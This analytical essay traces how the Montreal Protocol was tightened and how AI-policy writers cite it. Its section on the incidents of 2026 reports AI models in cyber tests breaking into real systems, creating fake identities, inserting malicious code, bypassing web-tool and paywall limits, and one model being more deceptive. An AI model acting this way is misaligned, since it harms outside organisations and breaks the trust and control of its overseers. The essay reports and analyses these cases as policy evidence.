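In March 1989 the environment ministers of the European Community, which had resisted deep cuts two years earlier, agreed in Brussels to phase out the CFCs and halons in the protocol. Joseph Farman, who had reported the ozone hole, welcomed the progress but attributed it to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* (Farman, 1990). Britain, which had opposed strict controls, also held an international conference in London in March 1989 to recruit more countries to the treaty.

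Delegates from about sixty countries met in London in June 1990 and agreed to cut production of the original CFCs by 50 per cent by 1995 and 85 per cent by 1997, and to end it by 2000. They extended the treaty's controls to ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Developing countries kept their ten-year delay and gained a fund to help them pay for the change, initially $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty.

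In February 1992 NASA announced that the ER-2 had measured even more chlorine monoxide over eastern Canada and New England than over Antarctica. Within days the US Senate voted unanimously for a faster phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. They acted on the chemical evidence alone. The Arctic hole that people feared did not open that spring, because the stratosphere warmed up in time.

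When the parties met in Copenhagen that November, Watson told them that ozone depletion was "significantly more serious" than in 1990. Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* (1992) credited such data with pushing delegates to speed up the phase-outs, although environmental groups left disappointed. The deadlines moved as follows for developed countries, with exemptions for essential uses:

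| Substance | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original CFCs | Halve by mid-1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Three halons | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Ten other CFCs | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |
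| HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs) | No limit | Reporting only | Cap from 1996, end by 2030 |
| Methyl bromide (a pesticide) | No limit | No limit | Freeze from 1995 |

Governments decided in London to stop making CFCs, and in Copenhagen they brought the deadline forward by four years. Mégie mistakenly dates the decision itself to Copenhagen.

### Evidence, substitutes and the review clause

*James G. Anderson Tribute* credits the chlorine and ozone graph with helping to bring about the London changes, made while the data were still preliminary, and then the Copenhagen changes. It gets the order of events right and does not credit Anderson with the 1987 treaty, though a tribute is bound to be generous.

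Governments might have tightened the treaty without any of this evidence. The protocol already required a review in 1990 and named the elimination of these chemicals as its final aim. Companies were also finding substitutes faster than they had predicted. In January 1988, two months before the panel reported, the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent made partly from citrus fruit could replace CFC-113 in some of its electronics work. Firms that had invested in alternatives had reason to want the old products off the market.

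The review clause let governments change the treaty, but they still needed a reason to do so. If they had met in 1990 with only the 1987 models, which predicted little ozone loss even under a worldwide freeze, a delegate who trusted those models could have argued that the existing cuts were already more than sufficient. The majority rule also applied only to chemicals already on the list. To add methyl chloroform or carbon tetrachloride, governments had to adopt and ratify an amendment, which took until August 1992.

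Cheaper substitutes are a better rival explanation. They would probably have led to deeper cuts at some point in the 1990s, at least for solvents and sprays. But the price of substitutes is an unlikely reason for a target of two parts per billion, or for DuPont to change its answer within three weeks. The evidence also caused some of the progress on substitutes, since companies invested more once they expected a complete ban.

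The evidence after 1987 probably caused most of the shift from a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out, and made it happen years earlier than costs alone would have. The availability of substitutes had more influence on the deadlines for individual chemicals. HCFCs also destroy ozone, but governments allowed them on the market until 2030 because manufacturers needed them to replace CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. Farmers who used methyl bromide to clear pests from the soil had no equally good replacement, so in Copenhagen governments only froze it.

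## How AI arguments cite the Montreal Protocol

People who write about AI policy use the Montreal Protocol to support at least four claims: that rival countries can cooperate, that governments can restrict a profitable technology, that a warning can produce a treaty if institutions are ready for it, and that governments will act before harm occurs.

The order of events in the 1980s matters to only some of these claims. Countries cooperated and CFC production fell whether or not anyone had already seen harm. But the treaty supports an argument about warnings only if the ozone hole came before it, and an argument for acting before harm only if the hole came later or doesn't count as harm.

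### Rival countries can cooperate

In September 2025 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for safer technology, devoted an episode of their podcast, Your Undivided Attention, to the treaty. In the episode, *The Crisis That United Humanity*, they interviewed Susan Solomon, who had led the 1986 expedition to McMurdo. The hosts wanted to show that a reckless race to build AI is not inevitable. A company that gave up CFCs on its own would have lost sales to its rivals, but governments eventually regulated all of them. Harris imagines a similar treaty for AI, in which countries hold their own companies to shared standards and experts share what they know about the risks.

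The hosts get the signing wrong. Harris says that 198 countries got together in the 1980s, and later says 190. The episode's official page, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), corrects the 190 to 198 and adds that all 198 members of the United Nations came to Montreal. Only 55 states and the European Community took part, and 24 of those states and the Community signed on the first day. The protocol has 198 parties today, including a few that are not UN members. Solomon is much closer when she mentions "some 25 countries" at the start.

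The Montreal Protocol began with a minority of countries that together made most of the CFCs, and its trade rules gave the others a reason to join. Its history therefore doesn't suggest that an AI treaty needs nearly every country from the beginning, as it might if the whole world had agreed within two years of the ozone hole's discovery.

Meer's opinion article *I asked ChatGPT whether humanity should regulate AI* also lists the protocol among treaties that all or nearly all countries joined, then warns that countries "have proved much better at forging pacts than at keeping them". The protocol is an odd example for that warning because few countries signed it at first, but factories had almost stopped making CFCs within ten years.

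Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other large dangers. He makes the comparison briefly in Look to the Stars' *Global Leaders Sign Elders Open Letter Calling for Bold Action*, which quotes him on a February 2024 letter about several global threats, including AI. "We've risen together to meet such crises before," he says, citing the ban on biological weapons and "rebuilding the ozone layer". "Rebuilding" overstates the result, since the treaty stopped the damage from growing and the layer is still recovering. Tegmark doesn't claim that governments acted early, and "crises" suggests that the trouble had already begun.

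*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, is more specific about when cooperation works. It credits the protocol's success to clear scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternatives, and economic arrangements that dealt with who would bear the costs. All three conditions describe the London amendment of 1990 better than the original treaty:

| Condition | September 1987 | June 1990 |
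|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Strong support for the theory, but no proof of what caused the ozone hole | Hole traced to CFCs; smaller losses found over northern latitudes |
| Alternatives | Available for sprays, mostly unproven for refrigerators and solvents | Companies finding substitutes faster than they had predicted |
| Help for poorer countries | Ten-year delay | Ten-year delay and a fund of at least $160 million |

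The list therefore explains why governments moved from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out better than it explains why they signed in 1987. Anyone who reads the list as a set of preconditions would expect an AI treaty to require more agreement than the negotiators in Montreal had.

### Governments can restrict a profitable technology

In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), Aaron Scher included the Montreal Protocol in a short list of precedents for regulating AI development, after nuclear arms control and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. He was answering people who think regulating AI development is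 crazy, and he told his audience to conclude only that such things "have been done before to some extent". He said the precedents did not make it normal or easy.

This argument hardly depends on dates. Scher describes the protocol as banning CFCs. Countries did not agree to a ban until they met in London in 1990, but a treaty that only halved production would also have shown that governments can restrict an industry.

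Scher's comparison of the money involved is less sound. He sets a CFC market of about $10 billion against the $4 trillion value of shares in Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, and concludes that AI is larger by roughly one and a half orders of magnitude, or about thirty times. But his two figures differ by a factor of 400. They also measure different things, because the value of a company's shares reflects all the profits investors expect in future. Comparing yearly sales would narrow the gap, as would counting the equipment that ran on CFCs, which American industry valued at more than $128 billion in 1986. AI is still the bigger business, but we can't tell by how much from Scher's figures.

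Scher thinks one difference makes restraint easier for AI than for weapons. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would also kill the people who built it. In this respect, CFCs are more like AI than like nuclear weapons, because the countries that made CFCs depended on the same ozone layer as everyone else.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning the training of any AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations, requiring approval above 10²², and restricting some research. Scher and colleagues base the case for acting now on forecasts, writing that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent and that no government should accept such a risk. The plan therefore asks governments to act before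 the harm occurs, but in his talk Scher uses ozone only to argue that a restriction is possible.

An older proposal is more ambitious. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single international laboratory to be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. In their conclusion, they write that after scientists discovered that CFCs were creating a hole in the ozone layer, countries agreed to phase out production and moved to "safer HFC technology".

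Some writers who cite the Montreal Protocol in arguments about AI correctly say that the ozone hole was discovered before the treaty, but they conflate two agreements. The 1987 treaty only required countries to halve CFC production. Governments agreed to the phase-out in 1990, after scientists had traced the hole to CFCs. The HFCs that replaced many CFCs are safer for ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut them too.

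Hausenloy and colleagues present all this as a precedent for their institution, but it supports only half of the plan. The protocol limited what existing companies could make. It did not move production into a shared factory with a monopoly. And when the authors argue that governments should control a technology before anyone has built it, their example is biological weapons, not CFCs. (That is not a perfect example either, since several countries had built such weapons before the 1972 convention banned them.)

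In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Baxter calls for a treaty "modelled on the Montreal Protocol" that would set standards for large clusters of AI chips and cap the size of training runs. The chip supply chain is narrow, as was the CFC industry, which five companies dominated. But Baxter wants a cap that countries can verify, and the ozone treaty is a weak model for verification because it relied on governments to report their own production and trade and had no inspectors to visit factories.

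In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses the ozone treaties for a more unusual purpose, to consider how a limit on AI should end. He compares them with seven other agreements, including the Paris Agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country may leave the Vienna Convention four years after joining, and similar terms apply to the protocol, but no country has left either. Finke also notes that the convention deferred the actual limits to a later protocol. He recommends a similar approach for AI, with a limit for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it.

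The ozone negotiators began with research and left the limits for later, whereas Finke would set the limit first and decide later how to lift it. A closer precedent for Finke's proposal is the clause in the 1987 protocol that let the parties vote to cancel the cut to 50 per cent. They never used it, because evidence after 1987 supported stricter limits.

### A warning works when institutions are ready

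Many people who work on AI policy expect a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger clear to governments and the public. The ozone hole is one of the more hopeful historical examples. On this view, its discovery could lead to a treaty within 28 months because UNEP had spent years on the problem and negotiators already had a framework convention and draft limits. Without that preparation, the discovery might have caused alarm but little action.

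Stephen Andersen, an economist, joined the EPA in 1986 to prepare for the negotiations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), he says that the Vienna Convention made something like the protocol possible. He says Joseph Farman's paper then came as "a tremendous reinforcement" to policymakers who had expected evidence to appear and wanted to be prepared for it. The institute had just given an award to Andersen, Solomon and, posthumously, Farman.

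The dates are consistent with only a limited version of the argument. The warning came too late to start the talks on a protocol, but it may have made the resulting agreement stronger.

Andersen also remembers scientists telling the negotiators that the hole might have another explanation and to "hold your fire" until the results were certain. He says there was still a lot of uncertainty in September 1987, but the policymakers talked to their own countries' scientists and felt confident enough to go ahead. He was speaking 34 years later, but his account suggests that the negotiators were thinking about the hole even though they could not use it as proof.

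He is less convincing about industry. He says that companies that used CFCs panicked as soon as the hole appeared and rushed to find alternatives, which helped the treaty happen so fast. But the announcements he describes, such as AT&T's citrus solvent, began in January 1988, four months after the signing. They better explain why governments could tighten the treaty in 1990.

The warning-shot argument sometimes includes the claim that DuPont stopped resisting because it already had profitable substitutes. On the podcast, Solomon calls it "an urban myth" that the companies had replacements ready to go. DuPont's refusal to give up CFCs as late as March 1988 supports her.

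In both interviews, Solomon explains the treaty's success by saying that people act on an environmental problem when it is personal, perceptible and practical to solve. Ozone loss was personal because it threatened to cause skin cancer, perceptible because anyone could look at a satellite picture of the hole, and practical to solve because substitutes existed or engineers could find them. Her point about perceptibility depends on people having seen the loss before they acted.

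Two of her details are wrong in ways that affect the lesson for AI. She says that spray cans accounted for 75 per cent of CFC use when the hole opened up, so ordinary shoppers controlled most of the problem. By 1983 aerosols accounted for only about a third of the main producers' sales of the two most common CFCs. Most of the rest went into products such as refrigerators, foam and electronics, for which shoppers had no substitute like roll-on deodorant.

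She also says, wrongly, that the original protocol only froze production and left later cuts as a hope. It scheduled cuts of 20 and then 50 per cent, as Andersen correctly says in the earlier interview, in which Solomon also took part. The podcast's hosts build on her mistake to conclude that countries could begin with a "skeleton" of an AI treaty and fill it in as the technology changes. The Vienna Convention was such a skeleton, but the protocol was not.

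Harris suggests that AI companions, the chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, could be AI's equivalent of the ozone hole. He says ozone loss seemed remote while it was confined to Antarctica and became personal when scientists found it in the Arctic, closer to where people live. Companions might make the risks of AI feel personal in the same way. *From Ozone to AI*, the Center for Humane Technology's newsletter about the episode, concludes that "when we see a crisis clearly, we can solve it", which is a claim about responding to a visible problem.

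### Governments will act before harm

None of these passages about ozone contains the explicit argument that governments limited CFCs before anyone had seen harm and should do the same with AI. The view that the treaty came before observed harm comes mainly from its negotiators, such as Benedick and Tolba.

Harris comes closest to saying that countries acted before harm was observed. He describes them meeting in Montreal over a "very abstract and kind of scientific and far off problem", and reasons that if they could do that for ozone, they should be able to do something about other technologies. Taken alone, his remark suggests that no harm had yet been seen. But a few minutes earlier Solomon had described losing half the ozone over Antarctica as an enormous shock, and the hosts had introduced the treaty as a response to the hole. The problem was far off only in that few people lived beneath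 the hole and nobody had yet traced an illness to it.

Solomon offers a better example when she correctly points out that Americans gave up spray cans "before the ozone hole was even discovered". She doubts that anything would have happened on ozone if they hadn't. However, she uses the boycott to argue that the public must demand change, not that governments can be trusted to act on a forecast.

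Near the end of the episode, she says the first question to ask about any mistake is how hard it would be to undo, and notes that CFCs stay in the air for a long time. One of the hosts replies that people should apply "much more precautionary principle" where a problem is much easier to create than to reverse. This is advice about what governments should do, and whether it is good advice doesn't depend on when they acted to protect the ozone layer.

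The Future of Life Institute praises its prizewinners for preventing much worse harm than had already occurred. Its *Future of Life Award* page says that they helped to avert "a climate catastrophe that could have ended agriculture worldwide". The danger was more to the ozone layer than to the climate, although CFCs also warm the planet. Models of a world without controls forecast an ozone loss that would have been very bad for crops, but they don't forecast harvests. The institute's *FLI Award 2021 Newsletter* (2021) recommends a video that draws lessons for global catastrophic threats from both ozone and smallpox. Smallpox had killed people for centuries before it was eradicated, so the shared lesson can hardly be that the world acted before harm.

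Writers on AI may avoid the stronger claim, that the protocol came before anyone had observed harm, because they do not need it. Someone who proposes a treaty usually has to answer the objection that rival countries will never agree, and the protocol is a counterexample whether or not harm had already been observed. The stronger claim is also awkward to make because the ozone hole is the part of the story that most people remember.

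### Doubts about the comparison

The most sceptical person in these texts is Solomon, who says she is no expert on AI. She says chemical companies could give up CFCs because they made little of their money from those chemicals and enjoyed inventing new products, while AI companies are thinking about the enormous sums they expect to earn. She adds that public pressure is harder to build because most people do not understand what AI is, and that the technology is so new that they have nothing to compare it with. When one of the hosts argued that a belief in inevitability was holding people back, she replied that this reflected his own fear of AI, and that others might welcome anything more technical.

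Scher adds that the features that make an AI system more useful also make it more dangerous, and that people do not yet agree that AI is dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points to the speed of AI development and the variety of organisations involved. These doubts concern money, speed and public opinion, and none of the doubters objects that the ozone hole was already public knowledge when governments signed the Protocol.

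## What the ozone timeline implies for AI arguments

Applying the ozone record to AI takes further argument, even for a reader who accepts every date in it. People who cite the Montreal Protocol may conclude that governments *can* act before harm, that they *usually will*, or that they *should*, and each conclusion needs different evidence.

### Can, usually will, should

The aerosol bans of the 1970s show that governments can act before harm, since they came before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. This is true whether or not the 1987 Montreal Protocol also came before harm. But the bans were cheap. The Protocol is the example of costly limits, and it came before harm only if harm means extra UV-B or injury to living things.

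No single treaty can establish that governments usually act before harm occurs. The ozone hole probably helped produce the deep cuts. If so, the treaty was partly a response to ozone loss that governments already knew about, which makes it weak evidence of foresight. Even if Benedick is right that forecasts produced the cuts, the treaty is only one favourable case, and people remember it because it went well.

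The record on other hazards is less encouraging. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which concludes a study of hazards from asbestos to mad cow disease, reports that many years or decades often passed between a warning and effective action, and in some cases more than a century. Clear examples of precaution were scarce even after the 1980s. A study of "late lessons" probably contains more failures than a random sample would, but it does not support the idea that governments usually act early.

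Whether governments should act before harm occurs depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, what people would give up to prevent it, and whether anyone could undo the damage. When governments limited CFCs has no bearing on any of these. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Replying that governments waited on ozone would not refute this argument, because they may have been wrong to wait.

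People also disagree about how much proof to require. The European Environment Agency lists several standards, from "scientifically based suspicion" through "reasonable grounds for concern" to "beyond reasonable doubt", and notes that each burdens different groups differently. The FDA banned aerosols on something like reasonable grounds for concern. In early March 1988, DuPont was still waiting for much stronger evidence. Two people could agree about everything AI systems have done so far and still disagree about which standard to apply.

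### Was ozone an easier case?

The main objection to the comparison is that scientists understood the threat to ozone far better than anyone understands the threat from AI. They could measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and their mechanism for ozone loss consisted of known reactions whose rates chemists could measure in a laboratory.

The Academy's 1976 forecast of ozone loss was a calculation that other scientists could repeat and correct. There is no agreed equivalent for an AI catastrophe. The estimates of extinction risk that Scher and colleagues rely on are expert opinions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended) and wider effects on society. It cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which fit no single category.

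But that calculation was a poor guide to what happened, because the theory identified the right cause but did not predict the place, season or size of the worst loss. An official who had insisted on a reliable forecast before acting would have waited until after the hole had opened.

The European Environment Agency uses *risk* for cases where people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, *uncertainty* where they have no sound basis for the probabilities, and *ignorance* where nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. It gives CFCs before 1974 as an example of ignorance, because nobody appreciated that an ozone hole was possible, but that ignorance lasted until the 1980s. The governments that banned aerosols thought they were dealing with uncertainty about a gradual loss of ozone, and did not know that a sudden one was possible.

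This is a good reply to anyone who demands precise forecasts, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. Governments knew what to cut because Molina and Rowland had found the cause. Although the forecasts were wrong, cutting CFC emissions was the right remedy, because it would lower chlorine levels and so reduce even the kinds of ozone loss that nobody had thought of.

It is much less clear what governments should cut to make AI safer. The usual candidate is the computing power that companies use to train models. Finke accepts that limiting it would not stop development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models. Unlike a tonne of CFC-11, which always contains the same amount of chlorine, a given amount of computing power produces a more capable model as methods improve.

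The ozone models were too optimistic about Antarctica, but we can't infer from that whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are too low or too high. By 1978, the ozone theory had passed tests that could have counted against it, such as the balloon flights of 1975. Someone who wants governments to act on a theory of AI danger needs comparable evidence.

### What would correspond to the ozone hole

The ozone hole was a measured loss in the ozone layer, the thing in danger according to the theory, and it came before anyone had measured an injury to people. In many accounts of AI catastrophe, the thing in danger is human control over AI systems. The closest counterpart to the ozone hole would therefore be a measured decline in how reliably these systems stay within their instructions and honestly report what they have done.

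Whether that would count as a "warning shot" depends on the definition. One of those collected in AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) requires a global catastrophe, which would exclude the ozone hole. A "warning sign" only has to increase concern about a larger danger. (AI Impacts also wrongly credits the hole with producing the earlier Vienna Convention.)

AI has already harmed some people, so it is too late to regulate it before it does any harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased hiring. People who propose to act "before harm" must mean some larger harm, and they should specify which.

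### The incidents of 2026

Several events that might count as warnings occurred during cybersecurity tests, in which an AI model tries to break into a simulated network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet.

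The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 such actions in the institute's testing, two of them by a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The 19 actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Axios also reports that OpenAI's own agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use.

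Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four more kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on the model's web tool

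Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that tests had found more deception than in the previous model.

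### Do they point to a larger danger?

People who fear losing control of AI have long argued that a system trained to complete tasks may treat restrictions as obstacles. These incidents fit that prediction and involve models from more than one company. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the cybersecurity incidents to the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as to bad security.

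An innocent explanation is that Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The scientists at McMurdo used the same logic when they checked which gases each explanation of the ozone hole predicted. Anthropic's result counts against the innocent explanation but doesn't rule it out, because it comes from a single edited record and one model.

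Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on some measures, such as laziness. If it was also more deceptive than its predecessor, that is a further worry, because it means a model can improve in other ways without becoming more honest.

There are good reasons not to read too much into these incidents. Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. Even in the four earlier incidents, Claude kept to its assigned exercise, did not hide its actions or coordinate with other agents, and in some cases tried to stop. Attacking the wrong computer during a hacking exercise is also far less serious than taking over the world. Claude was running without the usual safeguards and had been assigned to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

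Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe as those four. This offers limited reassurance because the search covered many kinds of tests and training, and in most of them the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. "Four in 481 million" is therefore not a failure rate. When the British institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and a network to break into, the model overstepped in about a fifth of the runs. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 records had also missed the records containing the fourth incident. The European Environment Agency warns against this kind of reassurance in its discussion of mad cow disease, where British officials cited an absence of evidence although nobody was looking for any.

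Most of all, AI researchers lack anything like the record from Halley Bay, where observers had measured ozone the same way for nearly thirty years. AI companies keep changing their models and tests, and Anthropic has begun to publish such reports more often, so a growing number of reported incidents could mean that models are getting worse or that people are looking harder.

On balance, the incidents are closer to the balloon measurements of 1975 than to the ozone hole. The balloons found CFCs in the stratosphere, as the theory required, and the incidents show that capable models will sometimes break limits to finish a task. Neither finding shows how large the eventual damage will be. Unlike the balloon measurements, though, the incidents affected real organisations.

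Better evidence may be possible. Anthropic researchers have looked for "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", such as an AI agent that alters records or hides a change to code. If independent testers ran the same tests on each new model for several years and found a steep rise in these failures, that evidence would be much more like the ozone hole.

### Company pauses and American bills

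OpenAI announced in August that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. According to the reporter Deepa Seetharaman, Astra had not been involved in the incident.

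In the same month, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations after its October findings.

These steps resemble those of S. C. Johnson and a few other companies, which gave up CFC sprays in the summer of 1975, before any federal law required it. But those companies gave up CFCs permanently and had a cheaper propellant available, whereas OpenAI resumed training within weeks. OpenAI's two-week pause also followed a real break-in. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of acting before harm because it relied on test results, although the company gave up only one release rather than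 a line of business.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. None was yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

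The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has separately given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

If Congress passed one of these bills, the closest ozone precedent would be the American aerosol ban, in which a leading producer country regulated its own industry first. But the ban covered only spray cans. Hairspray was a trivial use of CFCs that accounted for much of the danger and had a cheap substitute. Advanced AI has no equivalent use, and the bills apply to the models themselves, whatever people use them for. The bills also differ from the Montreal Protocol, which capped the total quantity of CFCs and did not require anyone to judge whether a particular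 product was safe.

Unlike the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, none of these company decisions or bills commits other countries to anything. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, argues that AI lacks an institution with both the technical knowledge and the diplomatic standing to bring rival countries together. It contrasts the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which did no harm abroad and led to no treaty, with the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, which spread fallout across Europe. Governments agreed on two conventions within five months of Chernobyl because the International Atomic Energy Agency was ready to draft them.

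So far the AI incidents look more like Three Mile Island, since companies could correct much of what went wrong themselves. But not all of the incidents have stayed within one country. The Milwaukee Sun mentions an OpenAI model that got into the database of Australia's health system.

### When a weak first treaty is enough

The Option Space also credits the protocol's "start-and-strengthen" design, in which governments accept modest limits first and tighten them later. But governments tighten modest limits only if something pushes them to. The controls that were meant to follow the American aerosol ban never came. Governments did tighten the 1987 treaty, but by then they had strong new evidence, which supporters of further controls in 1980 had lacked.

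The treaty also had time on its side. Each year of delay lengthened the ozone layer's recovery, but the layer could still recover.

Finke describes ozone loss as slow and roughly linear but AI development as fast and exponential, so he would limit AI from the start. His proposed agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension.

"Linear" describes the build-up of chlorine better than the loss of ozone. Large losses over Antarctica began only when chlorine crossed a threshold nobody had known about. Starting with limited controls and strengthening them later still worked because the worst loss was seasonal, mostly over an almost uninhabited continent, and reversible.

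For a weak first agreement on AI to work equally well, several things would have to be true:

- **Dangerous abilities would have to grow slowly.** It took governments 33 months to get from the Montreal Protocol to the London phase-out. OpenAI was still preparing Astra for release on 1 September 2026, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the month was over.
- **A clear warning would have to come in time.** Finke points out that an absence of incidents under an agreement would be only weak evidence that it was safe to go further.
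- **People would have to be able to undo the damage.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could never recover, so nobody could learn from it and try again. Copies are a problem as well. Chlorine eventually leaves the atmosphere, but a government cannot recall an AI model once people have copied it around the world.
- **The first rules would have to make stricter ones easier.** Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, fears the opposite of a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. He argues that it could use up the political opportunity and might even make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

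These conditions probably hold for many of the harms AI can do, including fraud and most computer break-ins. For those, passing a modest law with a fixed review date may well be better than waiting a long time for a perfect one. Small first steps can also be useful later. For example, after Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and it became the model for an international one after Chernobyl.

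The conditions are least likely to hold for the catastrophes that Miotti and Scher want to prevent. If the first unmistakable sign of losing control of an AI system came after people could no longer stop it, it would be too late to strengthen a weak treaty as the London amendment strengthened the Montreal Protocol. Finke's approach of starting with strict limits suits that danger better, but it would be harder to negotiate. Governments could sign in Montreal partly because the first cuts were small and years away.

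### An ozone argument that fits the dates

Someone who wants governments to limit AI could still make a sound argument from ozone. A few governments banned the most dispensable use of CFCs because of a partly tested theory. Then, before the ozone hole was public knowledge, governments agreed to keep working on a treaty. They agreed to halve production in developed countries before scientists had proved what caused the hole or measured any injury from it. They decided to end production only after scientists had proved the cause.

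Governments can therefore agree to restrict a profitable industry before they have proof of the cause or evidence that people have been injured. They can make much better use of a warning if they are already negotiating when it comes.
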